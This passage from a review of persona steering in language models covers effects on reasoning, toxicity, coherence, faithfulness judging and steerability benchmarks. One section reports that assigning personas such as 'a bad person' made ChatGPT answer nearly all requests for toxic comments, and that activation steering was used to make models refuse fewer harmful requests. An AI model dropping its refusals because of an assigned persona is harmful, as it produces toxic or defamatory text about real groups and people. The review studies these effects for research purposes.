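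Later results are mixed. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) cites one earlier study in which role-playing lowered reasoning scores on some datasets and another in which personas brought no improvement beyond chance. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) changed only the words naming the persona and measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This probability was lower when the persona was a student described negatively than when it was a student described positively. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.0027.

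The answer format may explain part of the contrast with ChatGPT-3.5. Gupta and colleagues had the models show their work, so a model could write that a disabled person couldn't solve the problem and then respond accordingly. A model that outputs only an answer letter can't write such a statement before answering.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, 2026) found much larger effects when they altered individual neurons instead of the prompt. They steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward the high and low ends of five personality traits, such as extraversion. All ten changes lowered average accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 percentage points. All ten also raised scores on an instruction-following test, by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

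Oddly, opposite personalities have the same kind of effect. Part of the damage may come from disturbing the neurons at all. A random change to the same number of neurons would test this. The trait also mattered, since the high and low ends of extraversion differed by about 12 points on average across models and tests. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

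These results suggest that more capable models are better protected, but the evidence is limited. The strongest model named here is GPT-4-Turbo, from 2023, and Chen and colleagues found their pattern in a single family of small models.

### Safety

A persona can also change how a model treats other people. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, told the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to speak exactly like each of 90 personas. Most were historical figures, but some were deliberately plain, such as "a good person". The model then had to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest rating from five attempts. They also measured how often the model complied with requests for toxic comments at all:

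| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The persona "a normal person" is almost a control, because it has no distinctive character. It raised toxicity only slightly, so most of the increase under "a bad person" comes from the persona being bad. But it nearly tripled the share of requests that the model answered, so playing any person at all seems to have made the model less likely to decline.

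Most of the prompts asked for something bad about the subject, so the figures measure how the model behaves under provocation. When it only had to complete sentences from a standard collection, the model scored 0.42 as "a bad person" and 0.09 unsteered. All of these results come from one early version of ChatGPT and don't establish how often a current assistant would behave this way.

Newer work covers changes to activations and a wider range of conduct. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to make up fewer facts, show less demographic bias or refuse fewer harmful requests. They then measured what happened on the tests they hadn't targeted. With $y$ as a score before steering, $y'$ as the score afterwards and $n$ as the number of untargeted tests, their measure of side effects is

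$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y' - y)^2}.$$

Because the formula squares the changes, gains and losses can't cancel out. A rise of 10 points on one test and a fall of 10 on another give an entanglement of 10, even though the average change is zero. The formula also counts improvements as side effects.

Reasoning was nearly unaffected, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. Social behaviours such as agreeing uncritically with the user, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations changed the most, with performance falling by as much as 76 percent. Removing refusals also often impaired the models' moral judgement, although this varied by model.

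Steering models to make up fewer facts also changed how often they agreed with left-leaning opinions. The shifts ranged from 25 percent toward the right to 28 percent toward the left. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, so no standard correction would fix both. An auditor who measures a model's politics before a developer adds this kind of steering would have to repeat the measurement afterward.

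Siu and colleagues show that steering a model for a narrow purpose can also change unrelated behavior, and that reasoning tests wouldn't detect these side effects. They didn't steer models toward values, so their experiments can't show whether making a model more egalitarian would also make it more flattering.

### Coherence

A strongly steered model may also begin to write incoherently. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by adding a direction to their activations. They used six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the persona and how coherent it was. Coherence collapsed as the researchers steered harder, and it collapsed sooner when they steered toward an extreme persona than away from one.

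Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, changed by less than 0.5 percent for every persona except the one that makes up facts, even at steering strengths where the model's text was already incoherent. Picking an answer letter takes a single token, and a model may still manage that long after it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. This may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found large losses on multi-step problems while Siu and colleagues, who mostly used multiple-choice reasoning tests, found almost none.

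Izawa and colleagues traced much of the persona's effect to three *attention heads*, small components that carry information between tokens. Steering only those heads preserved coherence better than altering the layer's combined output.

Prompting usually does less damage than activation methods, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a possible reason in *Steer Like the LLM*. They compared a model's activations at each token with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas common activation methods apply the same strength at every token. An activation method that varies its strength as the prompt does performed better than other activation methods, particularly when the researchers required coherent text.

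### More strength, or a better method?

Stronger steering usually has worse side effects, so it is fair to compare methods' side effects only when the methods have about the same effect on the target. Suppose one method raises a persona score by 80 points and lowers coherence by 15, while another raises it by 40 and lowers coherence by 5. The second has the better ratio, 8 against 5.3, but doubling its strength might lower coherence by 40. Siu and colleagues report such ratios, and one method has some of the highest for reducing bias mainly because it changes very little.

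*DIAL* (2026) makes a comparison at equal effect possible. It describes a small add-on that edits a model's activations, with a setting $\alpha$ for how closely the model should follow an instruction. The add-on learns to imitate a mixture of the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction in the prompt:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\ \pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

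At $\alpha = 1$, the mixture is the same as ordinary prompting. If only two words are possible and the instruction raises the probability of one from 20 to 50 percent, the mixture gives that word 33 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 80 percent at $\alpha = 2$. The add-on follows this mixture only approximately and is usually weaker at the same setting.

The researchers tested seven personas, such as humorous, impolite and evil, and had three model judges rate persona expression and coherence from 0 to 100. Prompting alone raised Gemma-2-9B's average persona score from 12.1 to 92.6. These are some of the results:

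| Model | Method | Persona | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Prompt | 86.9 | 78.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Add-on, $\alpha = 2$ | 86.7 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt and add-on, $\alpha = 2$ | 94.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt and add-on, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt and add-on, $\alpha = 2$ | 93.7 | 58.1 |

On Ministral, the two methods expressed the personas equally strongly, but the add-on's replies scored 33.5 points lower on coherence. On Llama, raising the strength setting from 0.5 to 2 raised the persona score by 1.6 points and lowered coherence by 26.3 points. When persona scores are already near the top of the scale, stronger steering can raise them only slightly and can still make replies less coherent.

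A separate test on Gemma used concepts instead of personas. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, the add-on expressed them as strongly as prompting, at 1.29 out of 2. Its overall score, which also counts fluency and following the user's request, was 1.20, while prompting scored 1.31.

Better methods can narrow the gap. At a similar level of concept expression, the add-on produced more fluent text than an earlier activation method (1.46 versus 1.33). Heyman and Vandeputte report that their token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on the same concept benchmark, AxBench. But *DIAL* lists a score of 0.900 for the single-layer version of that method on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.049 for prompting, so the method's advantage may depend on the version and the model.

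The main reason to use the add-on despite its drawbacks is that it gives control over intermediate levels. Writing "follow this instruction at adherence level 0.5" in the prompt barely weakened the personas, while the add-on's scores rose steadily with its setting. Someone who wants a mildly humorous assistant may get closer with the add-on, and low settings damage coherence less than high ones.

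### When is a change a defect?

Researchers disagree about what a persona should change. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) adopts three goals from earlier work: expert personas should improve performance, irrelevant details should do no harm, and the output should reflect a detail when it matters to the task. Under these goals, whether a change in the output is a defect depends on whether the persona detail that caused it is relevant to the task.

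Steering clearly shouldn't change a model's arithmetic. A model playing a rural conservative may attack a farm subsidy in blunter language than it would normally use, and may bring up loyalty and tradition without being asked, but it should still calculate the subsidy correctly. Likewise, a model playing a religious person should still get chemistry right, because being religious doesn't make someone know less chemistry.

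A persona can legitimately change a model's answer when the judgement is subjective. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a leading model judged texts as 1,500 different personas. On one task, its agreement with human labels varied by persona from 0.416 to 0.792, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between the best and worst personas overstates the effect of a typical one. Some of the disagreement with the labels may reflect the personas faithfully, since people with different outlooks judge such texts differently, but scoring every persona against the same labels counts that disagreement as error.

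Toxicity can be a requested part of a persona or a side effect of it. The toxic replies from "a bad person" were largely what the prompt asked for, even if a developer has good reasons to block them. A bad person who said only kind things would be a poor portrayal. Giving ChatGPT the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled its toxicity, though that prompt didn't clearly call for it. Deshpande and colleagues warn that such output may defame the people it imitates. Comparing it with Ali's recorded interviews would show how much of the harshness was his.

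Successful steering can lower a coherence score. Izawa and colleagues used a measure that scores replies higher if they contain no made-up facts, but one of their six personas was supposed to make up facts, so portraying it well lowers the score. The seven personas in *DIAL* include a similar one, so the average coherence reported there may have the same problem. This is unlikely to explain the gap on Ministral, because both methods portrayed the same seven personas about equally strongly on average.

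Whether a change in ability is a problem also depends on the purpose of the steering. A tutor that adopts a ten-year-old's way of speaking should still know algebra, so the right comparison is the model's own score without the persona. A researcher who simulates how ten-year-olds will do on an exam needs the model to fail at algebra and to make the mistakes children make, so the right comparison is the answers of real ten-year-olds.

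## Who can judge whether a perspective is rendered faithfully?

A teacher can mark a simulated ten-year-old's algebra with an answer key, but no answer key exists for a paragraph in which a model, speaking as a rural conservative, explains its view of gun laws. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge such writing, and sometimes paid crowd workers. They could also use *in-group raters*, people who belong to the group or hold the view themselves.

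| | What they can draw on | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Descriptions of the group in the prompt and in training data | Scores that depend on the judge, the wording and the style of the text | Low, even for thousands of texts |
| Crowd worker | General knowledge and second-hand impressions | Stereotypes about unfamiliar groups | Wages for every text |
| In-group rater | Their own views and experience | Taking their own view for the group's, or preferring a flattering portrayal | Wages, plus recruitment, which is hard for small groups |

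### Ratings and rankings

The simplest way to use a model judge is to have it give each text a number. The *VALUEFLOW* researchers had several models rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes a value) to 10 (strongly supports it), using 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. *VALUEFLOW* compares these ratings with scores from its ranking method:

| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
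| Scores that changed sign between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct sign, according to human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Correct order of two texts, according to human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking helps because judges use the same scale differently. One may give two texts 3 and 6 while another gives them 7 and 9, but both put the texts in the same order. Some of the fall in variance could also come from squeezing all scores toward the middle. That wouldn't change any signs, though, so the drop in sign changes is better evidence that ranking makes judges agree more.

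The researchers turn rankings into scores with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the most supportive text, then the most supportive of those left, and so on. Each text has a hidden strength $\theta$, and for three texts the probability of the order A, B, C is

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}+e^{\theta_C}} \times \frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_B}+e^{\theta_C}}.$$

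Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are about 4, 2 and 1. The judge then picks A first with probability 4/7 and B next with probability 2/3, so this order has a probability of about 38 percent. The reverse order has a probability of about 5 percent. In practice the strengths are unknown, so researchers look for the values that make the observed rankings most likely.

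To score a new reply, they keep the strengths of a set of example texts fixed and estimate only the reply's. If a judge places a reply between A and C in the example above, its most likely strength is 0.80, slightly more than halfway from C to A. In practice, the judge ranks each reply against five example texts at a time, chosen to cover the whole scale, and repeats this three times.

The researchers also compared the scores of their example texts with the judgements of 25 people. The scores differed from these judgements by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for four models that rated texts directly. When people chose the more supportive of two texts, their choice matched the scores 85.3 percent of the time.

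This is good evidence that ranking measures how strongly a text supports a value, but much weaker evidence that it measures faithfulness. A reply that repeats "equality matters more than anything" may outrank a socialist's argument about rent control, even though the argument sounds more like someone who cares about equality.

### Judging on someone's behalf

A judge can also use a description of a person to predict what that person would think of a text. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this with pairs of responses where the person's own answer was already known. GPT-4 was right 63.5 percent of the time on OpinionQA, where guessing would score 50 percent, and 72.8 percent of the time on PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to chatbot replies.

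GPT-4's higher accuracy on PRISM is weak evidence that it can judge from a particular person's perspective. When the researchers removed everything from the PRISM descriptions except the person's religion, accuracy stayed at about 73 percent. Many pairs contained one reply that was simply better, so the judge could pick it without knowing much about the person. On OpinionQA, the same change lowered accuracy by between four and five points, to about 59 percent.

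Dong and colleagues also had the judge give a certainty score from 1 to 100 for each judgment. GPT-4's score was at least 80 in 16 percent of the OpinionQA cases. It was right in 80 percent of those and in 60 percent of the others. They recommend relying on the high-certainty cases, but this changes what the test measures. Certainty is presumably highest for people whose opinions follow from their background, and a model that portrays everyone as a stereotype would do well on those people.

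Crowd workers did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same descriptions for 300 OpinionQA cases. The majority view of three workers was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for GPT-4. On the cases where each was most confident, GPT-4 was right in 79.2 percent of 48 cases and the workers in 71.4 percent of 42, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Both were probably limited by descriptions that didn't contain enough information.

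More information creates a different problem, because the judge has to find the part that matters. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined the values of 18 real World Values Survey respondents with 16 sets of style preferences, such as short, warm and confident replies, to make 288 user profiles. Each full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. GPT-4o wrote replies to questions such as "Should I believe in God?" from opposing points of view and in different styles, which produced 165,888 comparisons. Four language models and two *reward models* (trained to score replies, often so that other models can learn from the scores) had to pick the reply that suited the user.

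The best judge was right about 75 percent of the time with the full profile and 42 percent of the time with no profile. With only the relevant facts, accuracy exceeded 99 percent. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. Still, it means the profile contained enough information to choose correctly, and the judges often failed to use it.

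The judges also gave too much weight to style. In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the judges favoured the stylistic match by 33 percentage points. This bias remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. A judge like this could give a high score to a model that imitates how rural conservatives talk but gets their opinions wrong.

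When given no profile, the judges tended to prefer secular replies, and most of them preferred long ones. If an evaluator doesn't describe the target fully, the judgments may therefore reflect the judge's own preferences.

### Members and outsiders

Human judges have preferences too, and they have little direct experience of some groups. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, warn against relying on whether people find a simulation believable, because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. If a model has learned the same stereotypes, an outsider may approve a stereotyped portrayal that a member of the group would object to.

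Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models portray identity groups as members describe themselves or as outsiders describe them. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, with 3,200 participants in the United States. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four models answered with the identity in the prompt. After removing explicit identity words, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of members and outsiders on six measures, some based on wording or meaning and others on the positions the texts took.

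The first question was what it is like to have the identity in American society. When the models portrayed a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The count was 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. On political questions, the models again resembled outsiders when they portrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but mostly not when they portrayed White people. The models showed no such effect when they judged whether a message was toxic.

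When asked about immigration and told to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned in one answer that it couldn't see images of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision are probably more likely to talk about immigration itself.

The outsiders and the models may resemble each other partly because both were playing a role, while the members wrote as themselves. Having members write as a typical member of their own group would help separate the effect of playing a role from the effect of being an outsider. The six measures also overlap, so 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be. The models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as models learn mainly from online text, which rarely identifies its author's background, but newer models would have to be tested to confirm this.

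Prompts that used a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often produced answers closer to those that Black men and women gave themselves. This fits the explanation, because what people write about themselves appears next to their names more often than next to such labels.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* offers a way to detect caricature, one kind of unfaithful portrayal, without a human judge. Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as a text that sets the persona apart from other people (*individuation*) by inflating its typical features (*exaggeration*). To test for individuation, they train a classifier to distinguish the persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person". If the classifier does no better than chance, the texts don't count as caricatures.

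For exaggeration, they generate texts by the persona with no topic and texts on the topic with no persona. They find the words that distinguish the two sets and use them to define a direction running from "about the topic" to "about the persona". With $c$ as the average similarity of a set of texts to this direction, the score is

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona, topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}.$$

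If the topic-only texts score −0.2, the persona-only texts 0.3, and the simulation 0.1, the simulation's exaggeration is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. An exaggeration of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would, and 1 means the text resembles the persona writing without a particular topic.

In forum posts, GPT-4 exaggerated non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas the most. It exaggerated more on broad topics such as health than on narrow ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. When the topic was computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism, while a person with no specified identity wrote about computers.

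The score misses stereotypes that fit the topic, a limit Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, GPT-4's portrayals of women had low exaggeration scores, even though one of the women was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The score can also be too strict, because it compares the model's portrayals only with its other outputs. If real conservatives mention politics when they discuss health, a faithful portrayal should do so too. Scoring group members' own posts on the same scale would provide a baseline for judging when a portrayal is too exaggerated.

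### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test in which people who hold a perspective judge whether someone else shares it. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his version, in which he joins five liberal social scientists in a chat room, liberal readers question everyone for an hour, and the readers then vote on who isn't a liberal. If a steered model took Caplan's place, the test would judge faithfulness by whether people who hold the perspective can distinguish the model from one of their own.

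People can pass an easy version of the Ideological Turing Test. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which 902 partisans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. About half were pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans, who earned more for correct guesses, tried to identify the pretenders. They did no better than chance, even with statements from their own side, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

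A text classifier correctly labeled about 70 percent of the statements as real or fake, so the two kinds differed in ways that readers missed. The difference may have had nothing to do with politics, since people might write in a different style when they describe their own beliefs. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the readers, because in a small test with 48 statements it mistook even more of the fakes for real statements than people did.

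Caplan's hour of questions would be a much harder test than a 100-word statement. Results on the ordinary Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as any human, also conflict. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports success in a test where each judge talks to a person and a model at the same time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. A claim that a model passes therefore means little without the length of the conversation and the rules for questioning.

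Even a demanding version of the test has trouble with groups whose members disagree. About a fifth of conservative Republicans in Pew's poll wanted stricter gun laws, and other conservatives might well judge that a text by such a person wasn't written by a conservative. The test should therefore report how often members accept texts by real members. If they accept 60 percent of real texts and 75 percent of the model's, that suggests the model writes what members expect or would like to hear. PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* reports a case of this kind.

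A test in which members judge one text at a time also doesn't measure variety. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the GPT models' 100 answers to a question tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Showing members 20 simulated texts beside 20 real ones would let them see this lack of variety.

A group member can judge whether someone in the group could have written a text, or whether the text expresses their own view. These are separate judgements, and a personal assistant needs the second. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues had members rate the models' texts in either way.

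### How much agreement is enough?

Before using a judge, researchers should compare its verdicts with those of members on the same texts. The raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because some matches happen by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the crowd workers in the study by Dong and colleagues agreed 59.7 percent of the time. They call this reasonably consistent, but with two equally common answers, chance alone gives 50 percent, so kappa is only 0.19. *VALUEFLOW*'s 85.3 percent would be about 0.71. The correction matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. Human checkers judged 98.6 percent of the sampled *EVALUESTEER* data valid and agreed 95.5 percent of the time, but two people who approve almost everything will agree about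 that often whatever they read.

A common rule of thumb for coding texts, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is to require agreement of at least 0.8 on a similar measure and to treat results between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. That is reasonable for deciding whether a text supports stricter gun laws, but too strict for deciding whether it sounds like a rural conservative if rural conservatives reach only 0.5 with one another. In that case, a judge should agree with members of the group about as well as another member does.

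A single agreement figure is still not enough to trust a steering result. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of faithful texts and a share $f$ of unfaithful ones. If both shares stay the same before and after steering, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (s - f) \times \text{true gain}.$$

If a judge accepts 80 percent of faithful texts ($s = 0.8$) and 20 percent of unfaithful ones ($f = 0.2$), a true gain of 30 points appears as 18, which is too small but has the right sign. A judge that becomes more lenient when a text uses the persona's vocabulary is a greater danger. If 40 percent of texts are faithful both before and after steering, but $f$ rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the share of accepted texts rises from 44 to 53 percent. The model appears to gain nine points without improving. The judges' preference for style in *EVALUESTEER* makes this a realistic worry.

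Researchers therefore need to check the judge separately on default and steered texts, and separately for each group. With 200 texts in each condition, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Having three group members spend a minute each on all 400 texts would take 20 hours per group, or $240 at the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid. If people did all the judging, scoring 500 replies from one model under one prompt on 32 values, with three rankings each, would take 800 hours and cost $9,600 at the same speed and wage.

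## How well do steerability benchmarks hold up?

Human judgements are expensive, so few researchers collect them for every new model. Most use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Five criteria help to decide how far to trust a benchmark. Its targets should come from real people rather than a model's portrayal of them. The text that steers the model should be independent of the questions, or a model can score well by repeating its prompt. Current scores should leave room for improvement, and there should be a human score on the same task to show how high a model could reasonably get. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should also rank models in roughly the same order.

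### How STEER-BENCH works

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models could answer as members of an online community. It used 2024 posts and comments from 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits (Reddit discussion forums), such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. For each topic that both forums in a pair discussed, GPT-4o was given 50 comments from each, with the forums' names hidden. In a single reply, it wrote three open questions with a short answer for each forum, and two four-option multiple-choice questions with the option each forum would pick.

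The researchers did this four times per topic, so each forum had 12 example answers for steering and eight questions for testing. The benchmark has about 5,500 multiple-choice items, but each question counts twice, once for each forum. These are three models' scores, as percentages of answers that matched GPT-4o's labels:

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
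|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| Examples on other topics | 58.2 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Forum's name | 60.7 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| Examples on the same topic | 64.3 | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| Name and examples on the same topic | 64.6 | 59.8 | 63.1 |

Llama scored highest of the 13 models, at 64.6 percent. But it scored 54.9 percent without being told which forum it was answering for, so steering added only about ten points.

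A model that doesn't know the forum can't adapt its answer to it, so it could be right at most half the time if the two forums' labels always differed. Llama scored 54.9 percent, so the labels must be the same for both forums on roughly a tenth of the questions, and probably on more, because Llama won't have guessed perfectly. Those questions don't test steering, so a stricter score would use only questions with different labels and count a success when the model gets both forums right.

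Some of the finer comparisons are unreliable. Mistral-7B scores 64.2 percent overall when given examples on the same topic, but its scores in the 19 subject areas range from 49.8 to 63.0 percent, and an average can't be higher than every number in it. Chen and colleagues cite this large gain as a sign that the model depends on its prompt. They also highlight a 53-point gap between two models on abortion, but that subject has only 32 items, so a score near 70 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points.

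DeepSeek-V3 scored between 26 and 32 percent in every condition, and random guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on too little English. A fault in how they read its answers seems at least as likely, because examples that helped most other models made no difference to DeepSeek-V3.

### The 81 percent

According to the abstract, human experts reach 81 percent accuracy against the same labels, which makes the models look about 16 points worse than people. The 81 percent appears to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between GPT-4o's labels and the pooled answers of four volunteers familiar with Reddit. Kappa is different from accuracy, and with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.815 means that about 91 percent of the answers match.

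The volunteers also had an easier task. For each topic, they twice saw a pair of responses and decided which forum would have written the first. They then answered one multiple-choice question with two options, while the models had four. The researchers dropped topics that a volunteer didn't know. If guessing is right a quarter of the time, Llama's 64.6 percent converts to a chance-corrected score of about 0.53. That is much further from the volunteers' 0.815 than 65 is from 81, but both gaps are between scores on different tasks.

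The human check suggests that people who know the forums can usually tell which of two answers GPT-4o assigned to which forum. It doesn't establish that the marked answer is the best of the four, or that a person from the forum would choose it. Several large models from different developers scored between 63 and 65 percent, and giving Llama 36 examples instead of 12 raised its score by only 0.2 points. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, or many questions may have a second answer that is just as good. Having forum members answer a few hundred of the four-option questions would help show which explanation is right.

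### Are a forum's posts its values?

Real posts are a better starting point than a model's description of a community, but people who post aren't a random sample of a forum's readers, and some come to argue with the regulars. Chen and colleagues treated every post and comment alike, so an atheist's objection in r/Christianity could count as evidence of what Christians think. Assigning one label per question also hides disagreement among a forum's members.

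Many of the forum pairs in *STEER-BENCH* don't differ in values. Xbox and PlayStation owners may disagree about storage drives, and r/science and r/askphilosophy aren't opponents. Even when the subject is divisive, a question may only test what came up in the thread. A sample item from the gender section is "What comparison is often made between bears and men in this discussion?" Someone with a feminist outlook could easily not know the answer. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts GPT-4o's summary of a forum's comments, which is related to but not the same as the forum's values.

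*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tries to stay closer to human judgment by adapting two existing datasets in which people had annotated several responses to each question. Researchers can then steer toward a response with a particular combination of attributes, but they are limited to the responses in the dataset. Ghate and colleagues object that another human-collected dataset lacks controlled variation, so researchers can't use it to isolate how a judge reacts to each combination of values and style. Their own benchmark uses model-written replies, which allow more control but are somewhat less realistic.

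### Three levels of detail

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SteerEval, a benchmark that varies how much a request leaves open. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets in each area at each of three levels. The first level specifies what to express, such as autonomy. The second specifies how to express it, for instance by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice. The third specifies how to do so in the text itself, for instance by including the word "self-authored".

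GPT-4.1-mini rated every reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, followed the user's request and read as fluent text. The harmonic mean combines the three ratings so that a very low one pulls the whole score down. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give 2, although their ordinary average is 3. These are scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
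|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Average difference in activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained direction in activations | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Control falls at finer levels only with activation steering. At the broadest level, two activation methods did as well as prompting, which scored near 3 at every level. At the finest level, one of the two activation methods did hardly better than no steering.

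Xu and colleagues relate the drop to theories of how the mind moves from goals to actions. A simpler explanation is that a prompt can include the required word, whereas an activation direction has to make the word more likely without the word being given. The third level therefore tests whether a method can insert a specific string, which matters little for portraying values, since a person who values equality doesn't have to use any particular word. The second level is more relevant, because a socialist and a Christian may both defend equality for different reasons.

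SteerEval uses separate questions for training and testing, and the researchers rewrote questions whose wording hinted at the target. But a language model wrote the targets and the sample answers, so annotators could check whether an answer fits its label, but not whether it resembles how self-reliant people talk. The main results also include no human-written answers for comparison. The three models tested date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a score near 3 doesn't show how much current models could still improve.

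### Echoing the prompt

Miehling and colleagues used separate statements for steering and testing, but took both from a collection that Perez and colleagues generated with language models in 2022. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026), 26 of the 38 datasets are personas from the same collection. Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half, used one half to find a steering direction, and measured on the other half how strongly that direction shifted six models' answers.

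Splitting the data prevents a model from scoring well by repeating a statement word for word, but statements in the two halves still resemble each other. Suppose the prompt contains "I enjoy helping people whenever I can" and the test asks whether the model would say "Helping others brings me joy". The model could agree simply because the sentences are similar. Including statements the model should reject doesn't solve the problem, because it could reject "Other people's problems bore me" simply for being unlike the prompt.

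Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steering worked best on datasets where the activations for the two sides were furthest apart relative to their spread (correlation 0.76). This separation helps predict whether a direction will work, but it could arise because the two sides differ clearly in outlook or because the model that wrote the text used different stock phrases for each. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations.

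Testing the same steering on statements from another source would help show whether echoing explains the effect. If a prompt raises agreement by 40 points on the remaining model-written statements but by only 10 points on survey questions about the same trait, most of the measured effect depends on the shared source. If agreement rises by 40 points on both, echoing is a much less likely explanation.

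### Scores near the top

Personality tests for models have a different problem, which is that simple methods already do very well on them. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of steering Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench. For each of five traits, the model acted out the high end and then the low end. GPT-4o rated each performance from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the two ratings.

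The total therefore runs from 2 to 10, but even 2 isn't the natural starting point. A model that ignores the prompt and always acts very agreeable gets 5 for the agreeable persona and 1 for the disagreeable one, a total of 6. Only the range from 6 to 10 is evidence of steering in both directions:

| Method | Average score | Share of the range from 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 8.39 | 60% |
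| More detailed prompt | 9.43 | 86% |
| The researchers' method, which adjusts neurons | 9.59 | 90% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 90% |

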